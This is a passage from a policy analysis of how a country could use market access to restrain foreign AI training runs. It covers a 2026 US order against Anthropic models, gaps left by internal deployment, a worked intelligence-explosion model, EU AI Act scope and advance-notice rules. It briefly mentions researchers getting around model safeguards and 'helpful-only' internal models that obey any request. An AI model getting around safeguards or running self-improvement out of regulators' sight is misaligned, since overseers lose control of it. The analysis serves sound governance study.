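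Rasser reports that the order followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The order's legal basis was uncertain, because software on an American server does not leave the country when a foreigner sends it a question. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and told the court that losing access was making its business less viable.

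On 26 June the US government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Fable 5 returned to the public on 30 June, after 18 days. Mythos was still available only to selected American organizations in mid-July, according to Tan's *China wants the world to use its AI* (2026).

Anthropic obeyed a doubtful order immediately because the United States has authority over the whole company, whereas A can only take away D's sales in A. The shutdown did no lasting damage to Anthropic's sales, since its revenue grew by about 47 percent in the following quarter. Losing every sale for 18 days at the second quarter's average rate would have cost it about $2.3 billion, and the order covered only two of its models. D could probably survive a short ban just as well, so A would have to convince D that its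 ban would last.

### Whether A can do without M

For customers outside the United States, the shutdown resembled an import ban that their own governments had not chosen. Any company that had built its work around Fable 5 had to find another model within hours. Rasser writes that the most advanced models used by America's allies are overwhelmingly American, and that many allies are trying to reduce this dependence.

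A's dependence on M weakens its threat to ban the model, because a ban would hurt A's hospitals and banks as well as D. If a ban would cost them $15 billion in a year and D $10 billion in sales, D might reasonably expect A to give in first. If a permitted model can do most of the same work, the cost to A might fall to $2 billion, making the threat much easier to believe. But D could also comply more easily, by offering A a permitted model of its own without giving up M elsewhere.

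Some companies already have alternatives. Kitson (2026) reports in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* that Coinbase and Shopify have used Chinese models with downloadable weights to cut costs, and that the start-up Lindy has moved all its traffic to DeepSeek. A company that stores the weights on its own machines can keep using the model even if the developer or its government later withdraws access.

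A may not get the next version, however. Tan writes that Chinese regulators met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including those with downloadable weights. If A replaced American models with Chinese ones, it could come to depend on Chinese developers instead of American ones.

Before announcing its condition, A could pay for computers on its own territory, keep copies of several permitted models and require hospitals to test a replacement before they need it. It could also apply the ban only to new models, so customers would lose an upgrade rather than a system they already use. D would then keep its existing revenue in A and risk only the revenue M could add.

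## Training runs whose models are never sold

D can avoid A's ban by using M only inside the company, for example to write software, design chips or do research on AI. A's condition applies only when a developer offers a model to customers, so it does not cover internal use, however large the training run.

The gap matters most if M can help with AI research. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. Fear of such a loop is one of the main reasons a government might want to halt a training run, and the loop can happen even if the developer never sells the model.

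### A loop without customers

Suppose D's researchers need 12 months to develop a new generation of models, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. If every generation takes the same amount of work, the next ones take 8 months, 5.3 months, 3.6 months and so on. The whole series adds up to

12 ÷ (1 − 1/1.5) = 36 months,

so on these assumptions D would get through any number of generations within three years. But if each generation also takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the two effects cancel out and every generation takes 12 months. An explosion therefore depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than the research gets harder. A shortage of chips for experiments could also slow the loop.

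D would have plenty of chips for running M. Each token takes about 4 × 10^12 operations, two for each of M's 2 trillion weights. If D sets aside a tenth of its 700,000 chips and they achieve 10 percent of full speed, they produce

70,000 × 10^14 ÷ (4 × 10^12) = 1.75 million tokens a second.

That is enough for 35,000 copies of M, each writing 50 tokens a second.

### What developers do with unreleased models

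Developers normally use their models before they sell them. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Anthropic's staff worked with several unfinished versions of Claude Opus 4.6, and more employees began using the model as training went on. The research organization METR estimated in early 2026 that developers' best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

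Some of this work improves AI itself. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, found ways to make data centres, chips and AI training more efficient. One of these cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's code and that Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". The 90 percent may include code from models that customers could also use, so it doesn't measure how much Anthropic relied on unreleased models.

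Internal use can also be riskier than sale. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions of models, which comply with any request. An internal model may also have permission to change the company's code and start training runs, which no outside customer could grant.

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos to the public because of its hacking abilities. It gave a preview to a small group of mainly American companies so that they could fix their software first. A critic quoted in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* objected that selective distribution creates a bottleneck and weakens Europe's technological sovereignty. The dispute was about who outside Anthropic should have the model. But a developer that considers a model too dangerous to sell may still consider it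 safe enough for its own researchers, and Kwon and Casper think competition gives companies strong reasons to use their most capable systems internally. Pistillo reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, has called letting AI systems train themselves "the ultimate risk".

### Three gaps in A's condition

| Case | What A can refuse | What A misses |
|---|---|---|
| D keeps M for its own use | Nothing, because D offers nothing | The run and everything D does with M |
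| D uses M, then offers it for sale | M | The run and the months of internal use |
| B's government pays for the run | Products that its contractors sell in A | A project that needs no customers |

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill from 2025, has the same gap domestically. It would make developers of advanced AI hand over code, training data and weights on request, but its ban covers only deployment, which it defines as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could use a powerful model internally for years without triggering the ban. Regulators could ask for information about the model, but only if they knew the company had it.

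If D does plan to sell M, A's refusal still comes late. Suppose D uses M for six months before offering it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. In that time D's whole site could perform another

700,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 1.6 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

D could therefore have finished training M's successor, with half as much compute again, by the day A refused M.

Governments have paid for training runs without needing to sell the results. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body funded by Abu Dhabi's government, published the weights of its Falcon 180B model for anyone to download. That run used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a seven-hundredth of M's. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as humans. If B's intelligence service trained a model for its own analysts, A could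 threaten the market access of the companies that built the data centre, but the service would have no sales to lose.

### Whether expected sales pay for the run

A's supporters could reply that the ban affects a run before it starts, even though A refuses the model only afterwards. A run like D's costs billions of dollars, and investors supply the money because they expect to earn it back from sales to customers. If A announces that it will refuse models from barred runs, investors expect less revenue, and D may never raise the money.

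This is plausible for a young company that has no other product and expects to find many of its customers in A. It is much less plausible for D, which can pay for M with sales of its permitted models. If M costs $3 billion to train and a model within the limit earns $60 billion a year, D needs only 5 percent of that revenue to pay for M, and some of it would come from customers in A. The threat to refuse M also would not deter D if D never meant to sell it, because D would then expect no revenue from M anywhere.

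Other developers have money from outside AI. Meta earned about $160 billion from advertising in 2024 and gave its Llama models away. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, paid for DeepSeek's early work. A hedge fund could profit from a model like M by using it to trade shares, without selling access to it. To threaten that income, A would have to restrict the fund's trading, which is a very different measure from barring a model from its market.

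Some investors are willing to wait for sales. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, planning to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 the company had raised about $3 billion. Its investors presumably expect large sales eventually, so a ban could worry them. But they might doubt that A would refuse such a valuable technology, or expect the company to earn enough in other countries.

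### Internal use under the EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties on developers who place a model on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about whether a developer can do that without offering the model to anyone. Quintais reads the Act as largely exempting models that a company uses only internally. Pistillo argues that it covers most of them. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts models they keep in-house.

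The European Commission takes a position in between. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as placed on the market if the company could not serve its customers without using the model internally, or if that internal use affects people's rights in the EU. If D used M to check every answer its chatbot gave to customers in Lyon, D would have placed M on the market, even though no customer used M directly.

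The case is harder when M is used for research. If M writes most of the code for D's next model, D may be unable to offer that model without M. D could reply that M was essential to inventing the product but not to providing it. The guidelines do not settle this. Orrick points out that the AI Office promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, but that the guidelines contain no significant explanation.

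The Act's text is ambiguous about whether it covers models that are never sold. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential for a product and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". M is far above the threshold for systemic risk, so D probably could not rely on the exemption for internal processes. But D could still argue that a model used only for research falls outside the definition.

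Pistillo's argument for covering M has four steps:

1. A model that does useful work inside a company is usually part of an AI system, which gives it tools and permissions.
2. The Act applies to a provider that puts such a system into service, including "for own use in the Union".
3. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market.
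4. The Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, but research aimed at better products is not scientific in this sense.

For the last step, he borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which separates laboratory experiments using less than a tonne of a substance a year from product development. By analogy, D could train a small deceptive model to study deception without falling under the Act, but it could not use M to improve its next product.

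The third step is the weakest because it depends on a recital, while the exclusion for research is in a binding article. Quintais's objection to recital 106, that a recital cannot create a duty, applies here too. Pistillo also quotes the Commission's example, "used for internal processes", without the conditions that follow, which makes it seem broader than it is. The comparison with chemicals is of limited help, since he concedes that pure science can be enormous, as at the Large Hadron Collider. His best argument is that if the Act covered internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on general-purpose ones, it would regulate the weaker systems and leave out the most dangerous. A court might well try to avoid that outcome, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

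Even if Pistillo is right, the Act applies only if there is a link with the EU. It would apply if D's staff in Paris used M, or if D sent them research that M had produced in B. D could avoid both by keeping M and its results out of its European offices. The EU would then have no authority over a research loop that ran entirely in B. If the Act did apply, it still would not stop D from training M.

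The EU had little success in examining Anthropic's Mythos model. In April 2026 the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the code of practice, which Anthropic had signed, requires developers to assess risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026)). The Commission then spent weeks asking for access to the model without getting it. On 1 July it confirmed that Anthropic's invitation to the EU's cybersecurity agency had not yet led to access, following the American export order (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)).

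The Commission has the power to evaluate unreleased models, according to Stan, but it may not know which ones to ask for. Kwon and Casper note that the code requires a detailed report only when a developer places a model on the market. For an internal model, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures. The AI Office is at least following the subject. Uuk reports that its review of technical developments for an advisory body in November covered the automation of AI research.

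### Refusing everything a developer sells

A could close the first gap by barring a developer from selling any model in A if the developer, or any company it controls, carries out a barred run. The ban would apply even if D never offered M, so D would risk all its revenue in A. If D earns $60 billion a year from permitted models and 15 percent of that comes from A, D would risk $9 billion a year.

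This would stop D if D expected M to save a few billion dollars in research costs, but not if D believed that M would start an intelligence explosion and put D permanently ahead of every rival. So the condition is least likely to stop the developers that A has most reason to fear.

American sanctions on Iran work similarly. Under a law passed in 2010, a foreign bank that does significant business with certain Iranian banks can lose its accounts at American banks, even if none of that business involves the United States. After the United States restored its sanctions in 2018, the French company Total withdrew from a large Iranian gas project, although the EU had forbidden European companies to comply. The threat clearly influenced companies, but it also led the EU to condemn such sanctions as contrary to international law, and A should expect the same complaint from B.

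In substance, the condition governs D's conduct in B, though A could say that it is only deciding who may sell in A. D's small model may not derive from M at all, so A would need another reason to refuse it. The best reason is that sales of the small model help pay for the next barred run. That connection is real, and D could not easily disprove it by keeping separate accounts, because money from A would free up other money for the run. But the same reasoning would let A punish D for anything D spends money on.

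The condition would also be harder to defend in a trade dispute. A would be refusing a model that could be identical to one it admits from F, and B would ask why A could not refuse only M. A could answer that refusing M does nothing about internal use, which is a good argument that the condition is necessary. But A would also have to treat its own developers equally. If its inspectors caught K in a barred run at home, A would have to shut down the run and ban everything K sells. If A were unwilling to do that to its own leading developer, it would have trouble justifying the ban on D.

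D could also leave the training run to Q, a separate company in B that sells nothing in A, and buy Q's research. A could extend the condition to anyone who buys research from Q, but it would then punish companies for someone else's run.

### Refusing what D makes with M's help

A narrower rule would admit D's unrelated products and refuse only models that M helped create. A already refuses models distilled from M. But D could have M design experiments, write training code and discover better methods, then use that work to train a successor with 9 × 10^26 FLOP. If the only help A counts is the use of M's weights or training on M's answers, that successor can enter the market, even though it is what the research loop produces.

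A could count any deliberate use of M in research, but it would then have to decide how long M's influence lasts. Suppose M finds a way to make training 1 percent faster, as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini. D would probably use the method to train every later model, so A would have to refuse them all. If D published the method, other developers would adopt it, including those in A. A could make an exception for published methods, but D would then have a reason to publish M's discoveries, which could speed up AI research everywhere.

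The rule would still be a condition on entry, because each refused model would have been made partly with the results of the barred run, much as TianRui's railway wheels were made with stolen trade secrets. That connection would weaken with each generation of models. It would also be hard to prove, since a model's weights do not show who devised the training method. D could also avoid the rule by keeping M's successors, like M itself, for internal use.

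### Requiring notice before a run

A duty to declare large runs in advance would address the timing gap. The AI Act already contains one. Providers must notify the Commission of models that will meet the condition for systemic risk (*Article 52*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. California and New York also require confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

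The duties that New York and the EU impose on AI developers depend on a link to the jurisdiction. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. The EU's duty applies to providers, and a developer that trains a model outside the EU for its own use may not count as one.

A could instead refuse the sale of any model whose developer had not declared the training run before it began. In 2005, a group of leading medical journal editors adopted a similar rule and stopped accepting clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance. The number of trials on the main American register rose from 13,153 in May to 22,714 in October. Researchers who might want to publish later had a good reason to register, whatever result they expected. D could have a similar reason to declare a run, since it may not know beforehand whether it will sell the model.

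But A refuses every model from a run above 10^27 FLOP anyway, so D would gain nothing by declaring one. A would have to attach the penalty to D's other products, for example by refusing all of them if D left any run above 10^26 FLOP undeclared, anywhere in the world. This condition is also company-wide, but it is much less demanding, because D only has to file a form and can still do the run. B would have less to complain about, and D would be more likely to comply. A would get several months' warning, which it could use to negotiate with B or to ask chip suppliers for help.

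A could go further and forbid D to start the run until A had approved it. EU merger law works this way. Companies with enough sales in the EU must notify the Commission of a merger and wait for its approval, even if they are all foreign. In 2001 the Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, another American company, although the American authorities had cleared it with conditions.

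The precedent helps A only in part, because the merged company would have sold in Europe and the Commission was worried about competition there. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission had lacked the power to review the takeover of Grail, an American maker of cancer tests with no sales in Europe. The court was interpreting the EU's merger regulation and did not decide what international law permits. Still, M resembles Grail if D never sells it. If A demanded approval, it would be openly governing conduct in B and would need to show that using M inside D's laboratory could cause substantial harm in A.

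Paper notices would not tell A how D used M after the run. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, which could let officials watch internal use directly. Lena argues that officials would also need to see the choices behind a company's safety claims, such as when it decided to stop testing. The EU could make such access a condition of sale, and a developer might accept. But the laboratory's own government would also have to let foreign officials work there. B might agree for a company like D, but it would be very unlikely to agree for a model its own intelligence service was training.
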